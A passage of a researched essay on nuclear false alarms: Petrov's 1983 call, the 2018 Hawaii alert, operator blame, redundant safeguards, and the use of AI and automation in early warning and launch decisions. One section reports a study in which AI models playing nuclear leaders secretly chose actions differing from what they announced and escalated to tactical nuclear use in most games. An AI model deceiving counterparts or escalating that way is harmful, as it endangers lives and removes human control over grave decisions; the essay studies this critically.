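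Petrov could have made a terrible mistake whichever way he decided. In 2015 he told the Associated Press that he had had no time to think about starting a war, but the same year he told a TIME reporter that he hadn't wanted to be responsible for one (Shuster, 2017, *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War*). In the film about him, he says he felt as though he were being led to an execution. He may have felt the fear at the time and understood it only later, or added it as he retold the story.

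The easiest way out of such a position is to pass the decision upwards. The BBC's article calls this the safe thing to do, and for Petrov personally it would have been. If he confirmed a false alarm, he would share the blame with the computer and every superior who believed it, but if he dismissed a real attack, he would bear the blame alone. An officer who passes on an alarm to be rid of the responsibility, rather than because his superiors need the information, is likely to leave out his doubts, since reporting them would make him partly responsible again.

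He was still afraid after he made the call. He told the Sun Journal that he was "not even close to 100 percent" sure and that the wait for the missiles was terrifying.

### Petrov after the alarm

Petrov's son Dmitry, who was 12 at the time, remembers his father staying at work for three days without sleep while a commission investigated, then coming home exhausted. His account appears in RFE/RL's *'Just Doing His Job'*, published after Petrov's death in 2017. According to the Washington Post's obituary, Petrov celebrated with half a litre of vodka, slept for 28 hours and went back to work.

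Petrov's superiors first praised him and, he said, promised him a reward. Then they reprimanded him for failing to fill in his logbook during the alarm. He had been holding a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other. Investigators need a complete log to establish what an officer saw and when, because later recollections can be inconsistent, as Petrov's were. But a job that requires one person to calm a room, assess an attack, brief headquarters and keep the log is badly designed, and the service could have given the log to somebody else.

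Petrov said the promised reward never came because the system's faults had embarrassed senior officers and scientists. Dawn's *'The man who saved the world' dies in Russia* (2017), a report from the news agency AFP, states that he received an award "for services to the Fatherland" some months later. Both accounts could be true if the award was for his service in general.

Accounts of how his career ended differ more widely. The Washington Post's obituary calls him a scapegoat, says the decision destroyed his career, and reports that the military reassigned him largely because of the logbook. Petrov told the Sun Journal that he was not promoted again, but that nobody had persecuted him and he kept commanding shifts in the bunker. The PIR Center article points out that he gave three different reasons for his discharge at various times: his wife's health, the logbook and the commission's search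 for a scapegoat. It asserts that he was actually discharged for disclosing the incident without permission.

That last claim is hard to believe. The article gives no source for it, and Petrov left the military in 1984, years before the story reached the press. The other reasons conflict less than they seem to, because he left two jobs. According to the Sun Journal, he moved in 1984 to a technical division that worked on satellites, then retired in 1993 to look after his wife, who had a brain tumour. The logbook and the commission could have contributed to the first departure, and his wife's illness explains the second. On this evidence, the military treated him ungenerously, but "destroyed" is probably too strong.

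Petrov kept silent for ten years, partly because he thought the failure shameful for the Soviet army. His wife, Raisa, believed he was a pilot. The film's director, Peter Anthony, told the Washington Post that she learned the truth when a Pravda journalist came to the door and congratulated her. Petrov slammed the door and told her the man was lying, because he was afraid somebody was testing him. When she later asked what he had done, he answered, "Nothing. I did nothing," according to Forces News' *Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov*.

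After his wife died, Petrov borrowed money to bury her and worked as a security guard on a building site to repay it. Anthony reported that at one point he boiled a leather belt in water to make soup. RFE/RL adds that he had a nervous breakdown some time after he retired. Mattern writes in *Forgotten Hero Honored* that the stress of the incident destroyed Petrov's health, but Mattern was president of the group that gave Petrov his first international award and had reason to tell a tragic story. Petrov had also nursed his dying wife and lived on a state pension while the Russian economy collapsed, so nobody can separate the effects of one night in 1983 from those of his other hardships.

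Fame came late to Petrov, and he didn't enjoy it much. He received awards at the United Nations and in Germany, met film stars, and got about a hundred letters of thanks from Europeans. Gunter relates in *Stanislav Petrov asked for nothing. We owe him everything* that he also threw Anthony out of his flat several times. When Shuster mentioned heroism, Petrov hissed "Nonsense!" He may have been modest, but someone who puts the odds at 50-50 may also sincerely feel that he made a good guess, and be uncomfortable when strangers treat it as certainty. Mattern quotes him as saying that he would once have liked some credit, and that he still had "a bitter feeling" about how he was treated.

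### The Hawaii missile alert

On 13 January 2018, a warning officer at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency alarmed Hawaii by acting on a false warning he believed was real, the mistake that Petrov avoided. The warning came from a drill rather than a sensor. At the change of shift, a supervisor telephoned the watch centre and pretended to be the US military's Pacific Command.

*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018), prepared for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American broadcasting regulator, describes how an officer responded to a drill by warning phones across the state of an incoming ballistic missile. The recording played for the drill began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included "this is not a drill", a phrase from the script for a real attack. The officer reported hearing "this is not a drill" but not "exercise". He chose the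 live alert from a menu that also offered a test alert. The software then showed the same confirmation prompt it used for tests, and he clicked "yes".

| Minutes after the alert | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | The officer's own phone sounds, and the watch centre learns that the alert was live |
| 2 | The agency's director tells the governor that it was false |
| 5 | The agency cancels further transmission, which does not correct the messages already sent |
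| 13 | It posts a denial on Facebook and Twitter |
| 17 | The governor, who did not know his Twitter password, shares the denial |
| 20 | Staff discuss how to send a correction |
| 23 | They reach the federal emergency agency, which agrees to the type of message within a minute |
| 38 | Phones, televisions and radios carry the correction |

Other officers in the room understood that it was a drill, which raises the question of whether he believed the attack was real or had pressed the wrong option and made up an excuse. He refused to speak to the FCC's investigators, so Wiley would not vouch for his written statement, but noted that he had correctly remembered "this is not a drill". The FCC's final report accepted that he believed the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*. The officer, who had been "100 percent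 sure" where Petrov had been half sure, said that somebody had picked up a telephone receiver and cut off part of the loudspeaker message, according to the same newspaper's *‘Button pusher’ feels ‘pretty guilty, devastated’ over false missile alert*.

Hawaii's internal inquiry was harder on him. Oliveira (2018), in *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018*, wrote that colleagues had been concerned about him for more than ten years, and that he had confused drills with real events at least twice before. When a supervisor told him to send the cancellation, he just sat there, and a colleague took his mouse and sent it. Oliveira counts this as a sign of poor performance. Shock at learning that he had frightened a whole state for nothing could also explain it, and Petrov froze too.

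He had little to do with the length of the delay. The agency had no message ready for a false alarm, though its planners had already identified the gap, and it wrongly believed it had to consult the federal agency before sending one. Its alert software was about a month old, and many staff thought their training on it was inadequate. Most important, in Wiley's view, nothing prevented one person from alerting the state by mistake.

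The agency first moved the warning officer to other duties. Its executive officer, Toby Clairmont, told the Honolulu Star-Advertiser that a caller had said to him, "Toby, you've got to shoot someone." KNKR's *Death threats for warning officer who triggered bogus missile alert* reports that police investigated death threats against the warning officer and his family. Clairmont compared the man's state of mind to that of a driver who has run over a child, and said that the agency needed to help him too. By the end of January, the agency had fired him. He spoke to reporters anonymously because he feared for his safety. In Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Ex-Hawaii worker ‘devastated’ about sending false missile alert*, he says that learning it was a drill was "like a body blow". In Civil Beat's *Hawaii man says he's devastated about sending missile alert* (2018), he insists that he followed his training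 and that the agency's leaders were to blame.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish's term for the position he thought he was in is "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A person in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame for an accident in an automated system they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed. The autopilot could not work without airspeed readings, so it handed control to two junior pilots, who had spent most of their careers monitoring computers. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the aircraft began to stall. As the nose rose further, the computer classed its readings as invalid and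 stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The cockpit controls also gave neither pilot any sign that the other was steering the opposite way. The aircraft crashed four minutes and twenty seconds after the first fault.

American news reports concentrated on the pilots' loss of "cognitive control", a phrase from the French accident report. Further down, they mentioned that Airbus already knew the tubes could ice up and had begun to replace them. Elish argues that the rules make it likely that the pilot will be blamed. Regulators consider an autopilot to be working properly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the pilot then fails, only the pilot can be found to have malfunctioned.

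Elish expects operators to take the blame mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the public instead blamed the software and the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known that anything was wrong, and investigators had already spent months on the cause by the time the story came out. The Hawaii alert only partly fits Elish's pattern, because investigators faulted the software and the management within weeks, and the agency's administrator resigned.

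She also acknowledges a limit to her argument. The Air France pilots did make the errors that crashed the aircraft, and in her view they should have had the knowledge and time to recover. A person can be unfairly singled out and still be partly at fault, so the useful question is how much of the blame they deserve.

Whether an operator is to blame for acting on a false alarm depends on whether they had, in practice and not just in a job description, the authority to act differently, information that would have led a competent person to do so, enough time to use it, and training for that kind of decision. The Patriot crew of 2003 had the authority, but they had only one minute and almost no independent information, and they had been trained to trust the system, so blaming them would be unfair. The Hawaii officer had full authority, which was part of the problem. His information was contradictory,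 and a colleague within earshot could have cleared it up in seconds, but his checklist stressed urgency and did not include asking anyone. He deserves some blame for not checking, but his agency deserves more because it made the check optional.

### Whether accountability makes people careful

The best argument for holding operators responsible is that it makes them more careful. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students they would have to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Those students followed fewer wrong instructions and missed fewer unannounced events than students with no such responsibility. The same approach had failed with professional pilots, perhaps because pilots already expect to answer for what they do.

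The kind of accountability matters. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of dozens of experiments, found that people think more carefully if they know beforehand that they will have to explain how they reached a decision to an audience whose opinion they don't know. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say it. If they learn only afterwards that they must explain themselves, they focus on defending what they did.

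Judging people by results alone can make matters worse. In 2014 the US Air Force discovered that about 90 missile launch officers at Malmstrom, the Montana base that had appeared on Petrov's screen, had taken part in cheating on proficiency tests or known about it. Most could have passed honestly, but their commanders had been using perfect scores to decide promotions, and the officers felt they could not make a single mistake. Results are an even poorer measure of warning officers, because anyone who dismissed every alarm would so far have had good results.

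Punishing one operator also affects the others. A Hawaii officer who watched a colleague lose his job and receive death threats over a false alert may hesitate before sending a real one, when people need every minute to find shelter. The experiments support telling officers in advance that they will have to explain their reasoning, whether or not the alarm was real, but they don't support threatening to dismiss officers for honest mistakes.

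### Moral injury and harm from one's own errors

Jonathan Shay, a psychiatrist who treated Vietnam veterans, used the term moral injury for the damage done when someone in legitimate authority betrays what is right in a high-stakes situation. *Moral Injury and Moral Repair in War Veterans* (Litz et al., 2009) broadened the term to cover the lasting harm of doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's deepest moral beliefs.

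The broader definition fits an operator who confirms an alarm he doesn't believe because the rules require it, and then sees the consequences. It fits the two real cases less well. The Hawaii officer thought he was warning people to take cover, so he didn't violate his own beliefs, however guilty he felt. Petrov did what he thought was right. His bitterness is closer to Shay's original meaning, since he felt that the institution he had served well had treated him badly. Most of the research concerns people who fought in wars, and someone who harms others through an honest mistake at a screen may suffer differently.

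Studies of health workers are more relevant to honest mistakes. In *Medical Error* (2000), the American doctor Albert Wu called clinicians who are traumatised by their own errors "second victims". Waterman and colleagues surveyed more than 3,000 doctors in the United States and Canada for *The Emotional Impact of Medical Errors on Practicing Physicians* (2007). After errors, 61% were more anxious about making another, 44% lost confidence and 42% had trouble sleeping. A third of those involved only in near misses also reported more stress. Only 10% thought that health care organisations supported them adequately.

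The figure for near misses is the most relevant to Petrov, who made no error but, as he saw it, came close to a catastrophe. The survey relied on doctors' own reports, so it can't show exactly how much of the stress the incidents caused. Doctors also have advantages a warning officer lacks. They go back to patients they can help, and nearly all their colleagues have made mistakes too. Petrov could not discuss the alarm with his wife, and hardly anyone alive had been through the same thing. But most of what the alarm could have caused never happened, while a doctor may have to face a grieving family.

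Some patients' advocates object to the phrase "second victim" because it can make a preventable error sound like bad luck. Their objection applies to Hawaii, where people spent up to 38 minutes believing they were about to die. People could help the officer and still acknowledge that he had done something wrong.

### What an institution may ask, and what it owes

States with missile-warning systems need somebody on duty, and adults can accept a hard job, but an officer's consent doesn't make every version of the job acceptable. An institution may fairly ask a person to judge alarms if that person can improve on the machine and has the means to do so. If the best policy is always to obey the alarm, as it was for the dairy worker with his milk tanks, the operator adds nothing to the decision and is there only to be blamed when it goes wrong. No institution is entitled to put people in this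 position. Elish borrows the term "liability sponge" for them.

An organisation that relies on one operator's judgement should give him practice with realistic alarms, shifts short enough for him to stay alert, and a way to report "I can't tell" without penalty. After a serious alarm it should relieve him at once, which the Soviet commission apparently did not do for three days. He should be able to discuss the alarm with someone who has the right security clearance. Investigators should publish the system's faults as promptly as they publish his, and the police should protect him if the public becomes hostile to him. Hawaii's agency offered counselling to its warning staff, and Oliveira's recommendations dealt mostly with software, procedures and training.

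An institution can still remove someone who can't do the job. If Oliveira's account is accurate, Hawaii's agency had good grounds to take this officer off missile warnings years before the alert. His colleagues had said they were not comfortable working with him, and he had already mistaken drills for real events. The agency should have moved him then, for the public's sake and his own.

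## Safeguards other than one person's judgement

Petrov said that any of his colleagues would have raised the alarm in 1983. If he was right, headquarters got a correct report only because he was covering for a sick officer. Any warning service that relies on individual judgement runs the same risk. If ten officers share the shifts equally and only three of them would doubt a convincing false alarm, there is a 70% chance that the officer on duty will believe it. Training might increase the number who would doubt it from three to six, but the result would still depend on who was on duty. A service can reduce that dependence by adding people, adding a different kind of sensor, improving the software or allowing more time to respond.

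### A second officer

Suppose two officers assess every alarm and each would accept a false one 20% of the time. If they err independently, both will accept it only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). But officers who look at the same screen don't err independently. Suppose 10% of false alarms look convincing enough on the display to mislead everyone, and each officer still errs 20% of the time overall. Each then errs independently on about 11% of the remaining false alarms. Together, they both accept the 10% that mislead everyone and another 1% by coincidence, or about 11% of all false alarms. A third officer would reduce this only to 10.1%, and no number of officers could bring it below 10%.

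Engineers have the same problem with duplicate components. Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, write that these rarely fail independently, for instance because the same outside stress acts on both. A duplicate generally still helps, but less than managers expect.

A second officer also creates a second chance to dismiss a real attack. If either officer can block a warning, and each wrongly dismisses 5% of real ones independently of the other, the pair will lose 9.75% of them (1 − 0.95²). The service could instead require both to agree to dismiss a warning. They would then lose only 0.25% of real warnings but pass on 36% of false ones.

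Headquarters can avoid this choice by having the officers report separately. With the same figures, the officers would disagree about 32% of false alarms but only 9.5% of real ones, so disagreement is evidence that the alarm is false. Headquarters loses that evidence if the officers must settle on one answer.

Armed forces apply a two-person rule to nuclear weapons, so that nobody handles one alone. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) reports that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. These rules protect well against a traitor because the second person probably isn't a traitor too. They give much less protection against a false alarm, which can mislead two loyal people at once. In Skitka's flight simulator, adding a second crew member did not change how often people followed wrong instructions.

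### When more people make a system less safe

The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argues that extra people can increase the danger. His article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) is about armed guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001, but its three arguments also apply to a warning centre.

Adding safeguards can create new common-cause failures, in which one fault defeats the whole system. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, gives the example of aircraft engines. Extra engines make it less likely that all of them will stop, but more likely that one will catch fire and destroy the plane. Similarly, an extra guard might be working for the attackers. In a warning centre, every extra command post needs another data link, and the false missile warnings of June 1980 came from a chip in the equipment that served those links.

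Sagan's second argument is that people try less hard when they expect others to do the job, which he calls social shirking. They also look to each other for cues, so two unsure officers may each take the other's silence for agreement. His third argument is overcompensation, in which people who feel protected take more risks. A government that trusts its checks might, for example, keep more missiles ready to fire at short notice.

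Bunn replied that the strength of these effects matters, and that nobody had published data on it. Sagan had illustrated shirking with a guard who is 75% effective alone and loses 15 percentage points for every colleague added. Bunn instead assumed that each added colleague reduces a guard's current effectiveness by a fixed proportion. The table shows the resulting chance that at least one guard does the job.

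| Guards | Each loses 15 points per colleague (Sagan) | Each loses 15% per colleague | Each loses 5% per colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Even on Sagan's assumption, the second guard helps, and the harm begins with the third. Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation supports Sagan on common-cause failure. In the simulation, shirking makes that problem worse, but overcompensation does not backfire by itself. Because the simulation starts from Sagan's mechanisms, it can show how they would interact but not how strong they are in real life.

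Bunn suggests measuring them in the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage. A warning service could similarly show the same simulated false alarms to officers working alone, in pairs and in threes.

### Arkhipov and the submarine B-59

There is little evidence that Vasily Arkhipov vetoed a nuclear torpedo launch on the submarine B-59 in October 1962, although the story is the best-known argument for involving a second person in such decisions.

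The story comes mainly from Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept team. In his recollection, printed in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002), the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouted that they would sink the Americans and die, but then controlled his anger. Orlov says Savitsky decided to surface after consulting Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, but does not describe a vote.

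Other accounts place the most dangerous moment after the submarine surfaced. An American aircraft flew low overhead with searchlights on and fired past the boat, and Savitsky thought he was under attack. According to Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalman and his equipment blocked the stairway down. Arkhipov, still outside, saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him. The National Security Archive, which published Ketov's version for the sixtieth anniversary, adds that the order never reached the torpedo officer.

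That officer, Anatoly Leonenko, remembered it differently. In his account, which Peace News takes from the historian Serhii Plokhy, Savitsky got down to the control room and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. Arkhipov then saw an American destroyer flashing an apology and shouted down to stop.

Neither Ketov nor Leonenko witnessed the exchange on the conning tower. Arkhipov did, but he left out his own part in his only known public account, a talk in 1997. He said only that after a couple of minutes "it became clear" that the aircraft had not been shooting at the submarine. He resented the press coverage and was defending the navy's reputation, so the omission is weak evidence either way.

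Peace News states as fact that three officers had to consent to using the torpedo. The National Security Archive (2012) reports only that the captains had oral instructions to use it if the Americans attacked and holed the submarine. A three-officer rule may have existed, but none of these recollections shows Arkhipov invoking the rule.

If the conning-tower accounts are right, Arkhipov helped because he could see something the captain had missed. A second officer in the control room, hearing the same gunfire, might have agreed with Savitsky. Arkhipov was also the brigade's chief of staff, so he could contradict the captain more easily than a subordinate could. But the brigade had sent four submarines, each with a nuclear torpedo, and he could be aboard only one.

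### A second kind of sensor

A second kind of sensor can help catch false alarms. On 5 October 1960, a new radar in Greenland warned NORAD, with a stated probability of 99.9%, that Soviet missiles were coming. The radar had picked up echoes from the Moon as it rose over Norway. "Salvific User Error" (*Survival*, 2026), by the political scientist Nathan Orlando, says the station corrected the error before NORAD told the president. The Russian-language outlet RTVI quotes the article at length. Another officer at the same radar screen would have seen the same echoes, but a sensor that detected hot rocket exhaust would have been very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment.

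In an earlier invented example, radar wrongly confirmed only one in 1,000 false satellite alarms. The table compares that with the officers' figures.

| Check on a satellite alarm (invented numbers) | False alarms that pass | Real warnings lost |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 20% | 5% |
| Two officers with a shared display, either can block | 11% | 9.75% |
| Two independent officers, either can block | 4% | 9.75% |
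| Radar must confirm | 0.1% | 10% |

Checking warnings against radar removes far more false alarms than adding a second officer, and loses about as many real warnings. This result depends on the sensors being independent, so engineers have to keep their data separate until it reaches the operator. In 1979 and 1980, officers recognised the false alarms because sensor data reached them by separate routes. If one computer had processed both kinds of data before anyone saw them, a single exercise tape could have made both show a false attack.

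An enemy might try to blind the radars, and radars can also miss an attack without any interference. A service can guard against both by treating a lack of radar confirmation as a reason to wait, not as proof of a false alarm.

A country planning to launch on warning may not have time to wait. By Blair's timetable, a president would have only two to seven minutes to decide after receiving both kinds of evidence. If a submarine fired from near the coast, he might have no time.

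### Writing the doubt into the software

At the Valdai forum on 1 October 2026, Vladimir Putin argued that a machine could not have done Petrov's job. He said any algorithm would have treated the signal as clear grounds for launching on warning, whereas an experienced officer suspected a fault. Mamrov (2026) reported the remarks in *Putin, Speaking of AI in the Army, Recalled the Feat of the Soviet Missile Officer Petrov* for Vesti, a Russian state news site.

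The Soviet computers would have done better with a simple rule that marked any alarm showing fewer than 20 missiles as unconfirmed until radar detected them too. They already sorted threats by size, so the rule would have needed little new information. It would have marked the five launches reported in 1983 as unconfirmed, and the radars would then have found nothing. Putin's claim is therefore true only of the program that ran that night.

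A rule like this doesn't depend on who is on duty, but it makes the same mistakes on every shift. The size limit would not have stopped the false alarm of 1979, when an exercise tape showed a mass attack, and it could delay the response to a real attack that used only a few missiles aimed at the country's leaders.

Putin's argument is stronger for faults that nobody has foreseen. A programmer could have written a rule about sunlight reflecting off high clouds only after somebody realised that clouds could look like missiles. Petrov didn't know about the clouds either, but he could still suspect that something was wrong. It is probably best to program every known reason for doubt into the computer and leave the officer to look for others. The officer then has to know which reasons the computer has already counted.

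### What AI could add to early warning

A machine-learning system learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reviews the case for using such systems in early warning. These systems could analyse far more data in a few minutes than a person can, and might reduce both false alarms and misses. A more accurate and timely warning would also give leaders longer to think.

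How well a system learns depends on the examples available. Satellites have recorded many rocket launches and vast numbers of fires, clouds and reflections, so engineers can train a system to tell exhaust from sunlight and then measure how often it is wrong. But AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that nobody has recordings of a nuclear war. To teach a system whether several real launches are an attack or a test, engineers would have to invent the attacks, and the system would learn their assumptions about what an enemy would do.

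The Soviet Union had a similar problem with VRYAN, a computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Its users selected information for it that tended to confirm their fears. Schwartz and Horowitz, who draw on a review by an American intelligence advisory board, write that this bias contributed to the Soviet alert during NATO's Able Archer exercise in 1983.

AI could introduce other errors. An enemy who understood the system might manipulate what its sensors detected, and AI Frontiers notes that engineers have found it very hard to make AI resistant to such manipulation. Officers might check a highly accurate system less carefully. A system that combined satellite and radar data into one probability would hide any disagreement between them.

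AI might also cause problems further up the chain of command. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that it could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis. More analysis is little help to a president who has only seven minutes to decide how to respond.

The risks of using AI are smallest when it is used for a narrow task that engineers can test, such as recognising reflections, and when officers can still see the original data from each sensor. However accurate the AI is, it can't independently confirm a satellite warning if it was trained only on satellite data.

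### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

Much of the recent alarm about AI and nuclear weapons comes from a study of how AI models escalate a conflict, not how they read a warning. In *AI Arms and Influence*, a study at King's College London, Payne (2026) had three models, all since superseded, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides predicted the other's move, announced what they intended to do, and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

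| Model | Games reaching tactical nuclear use | Games reaching threats of a strategic strike | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In Payne's paper, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, a category that begins with alerts and posturing, in 95% of games. AI Frontiers reports this as the models having "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time", but all-out war was rare. Gemini deliberately chose it once. GPT-5.2's 14% rate of all-out war represents two games. In both, the simulation's accident rule, which occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one, turned a lesser action into all-out war.

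The models' readiness to use tactical weapons is still disturbing, as is their failure to ever choose even a minor concession. But no model had to decide whether an attack was real. The accident rule came closest to testing this, because the other side could not tell an accident from a deliberate move. That move had still happened in the game, whereas the launches on Petrov's screen were a false alarm caused by sunlight. A model's aggression or caution in these games therefore doesn't show how well it would detect false alarms.

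Payne's results on deadlines matter more for missile warning. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not fully explain the difference. Still, anyone testing an AI system for use in a nuclear crisis should do so under severe time pressure, because a model that seems restrained without a deadline may behave differently with one.

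### Taking the person out

Some strategists think human hesitation is the weakness. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, whom Schwartz and Horowitz quote, argue that new weapons leave so little time to respond that the United States may need an automated system to guarantee retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system close to this, called Perimeter or Dead Hand. Once operators switched it on, it monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker, so a person still took the last step.

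Schwartz and Horowitz examine a different advantage of automation, that it might make a threat more believable. A leader who threatens nuclear war may be bluffing, because carrying out the threat could destroy his own country. That danger doesn't stop a computer unless someone programs the computer to account for it. The argument goes back to the strategist Thomas Schelling and the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other must swerve to avoid a crash.

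Three experiments compared a nuclear threat under human control with an automated one. The participants were 800 members of the British public, about 1,060 others, and 117 members of Parliament. They read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had threatened a nuclear strike if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. In one version Putin kept control of the decision, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detected the NATO action.

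In Schwartz and Horowitz's first experiment, people put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike 12.3 percentage points higher if the threat was automated, and the share who strongly opposed defying the threat rose from 10.9% to 20%. This version told people that a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the later experiments to make the test harder. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) report a gap of just over 13 points among more than 1,000 members of the public. The members of Parliament who took part were nine points more willing to back down when the threat was automated, but on average they found it no more believable.

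The MPs' result doesn't fit well with the theory that people back down because they believe the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been cautious because they were less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge. That is possible, but the nine-point difference amounts to only about ten of the 117 MPs.

The experiment also made the automation easier to believe in than it would be in reality, because participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. A real government would struggle to prove that its system was on without revealing how it worked, and could gain from bluffing. The evidence therefore supports a modest effect on people who accept that the automation is real.

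Automation makes a threat more credible only to the extent that people can't stop the launch, which also keeps them from stopping one triggered by a false alarm. In the Estonian scenario, a sensor that mistook a flock of birds for NATO aircraft could start a nuclear war. Automation also adds the most credibility to threats that a leader would have good reason not to carry out. It adds little to a country's threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which is already believable. Schwartz and Horowitz themselves advise NATO countries not to automate launches.

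According to RTVI's account of "Salvific User Error", Orlando argues that doubt, fear and caution, the human weaknesses that automation would remove, make deterrence more stable, and that people have prevented nuclear war by departing from their instructions. He thinks AI could help with intelligence and analysis but should not decide whether to launch. He also says AI handles unfamiliar situations badly, though his example, ChatGPT-4 failing to explain its reasoning, involves a model that is now several generations old.

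His historical evidence doesn't fully support his conclusion. He writes that Petrov did nothing, but Petrov telephoned headquarters. He also writes that a report would almost certainly have led to a launch, which Podvig's account of Soviet procedure makes unlikely. In the Greenland case, the radar station found its own mistake, so nobody had to disobey anything. Anyone arguing for human error also has to count the false alarms that "user error" has caused. Somebody probably put the exercise data into NORAD's live computer in 1979, and an officer in Hawaii sent a real alert during a drill.

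Orlando also concedes, in favour of automation, that an enemy is less likely to attack if it suspects that retaliation will be automatic and free of conscience. But an enemy can suspect this even if a person is still in control, so this is at most a reason to keep the enemy unsure whether retaliation is automatic.

Orlando's argument holds only in that a person may notice something the designers did not foresee. To use this without relying on disobedience, a service can give people the authority to stop a launch but not to start one alone, and require them to pass on every warning along with any doubts they have.

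### A slower response

If a country ends launch on warning, its leaders can wait for radar confirmation. If half an hour passes after a reported launch from Russia without an explosion, they know the alarm was false. No sensor or officer has to be right within three minutes. Waiting also exposes false alarms caused by faults nobody has thought of.

Deciding in advance to wait would also help with faster weapons. AI Frontiers expects hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre to avoid detection, to cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. This would put great pressure on leaders who intend to fire first, but much less on those who have already decided to wait.

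The main drawback is for a country whose missiles and leaders might not survive an attack. It might give more officers the authority to launch, or build its own Dead Hand, and either would bring new risks.

The invented numbers used earlier can help compare keeping the option to launch early with giving it up. They assumed a loss of 100,000 units for launching on a false alarm and 10,000 for failing to launch in a real attack. On a calm day, about 0.9% of alarms are real, so a country that never launches early loses an average of about 94 units per alarm. A country that keeps the option, and always uses it in a real attack, loses more than that if it launches on more than about one in 1,000 false alarms. In a crisis, when about half of alarms are real, that threshold rises to about one in ten.

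By this calculation, the case for ending launch on warning is stronger on an ordinary day than in a crisis, and it weakens as the other safeguards improve. The calculation leaves out deterrence, so if the option of launching early discourages some attacks, giving it up would do more harm than these figures show.

Nobody knows how often leaders would launch by mistake in response to a serious false alarm, and there have been too few such alarms to show whether the rate is one in ten or one in 1,000. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, discusses this difficulty using Sagan's phrase "the catch 22 of close calls".

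A promise to wait is also hard for other countries to verify, and leaders could abandon it in a crisis. Removing warheads from missiles would be more convincing, because putting them back takes time. But if both sides began putting them back during a confrontation, each might fear that the other would finish first. A country can avoid that race by keeping its warheads on its missiles and changing its plans, training and launch procedures so that nobody prepares to fire on a warning alone. Rivals would have less proof of this change, but the country's own false alarms would be less dangerous even if rivals doubted it.

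The duty officer would still have to judge alarms under this policy, because if he dismissed a real one, people in the target cities would lose minutes they needed to reach shelter.

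## Rules that require human control, and what they ask of the operator

Since 2022 several nuclear powers have promised that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons as armed forces adopt AI. Most of these promises focus on the decision to fire, with much less attention to the duty officer who must judge, minutes earlier, whether a warning is true. A rule can require an officer to be present without ensuring that he has what he needs to catch a false alarm.

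### What governments have promised

In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former US official Chris McGuire recalls proposing in 2021 that the United States rule out AI for nuclear decision-making, an idea he says Defense Department staff found weird. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government nevertheless promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France adopted similar wording that year. The United States maintained the promise in its report to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Kimball (2026) quotes in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*.

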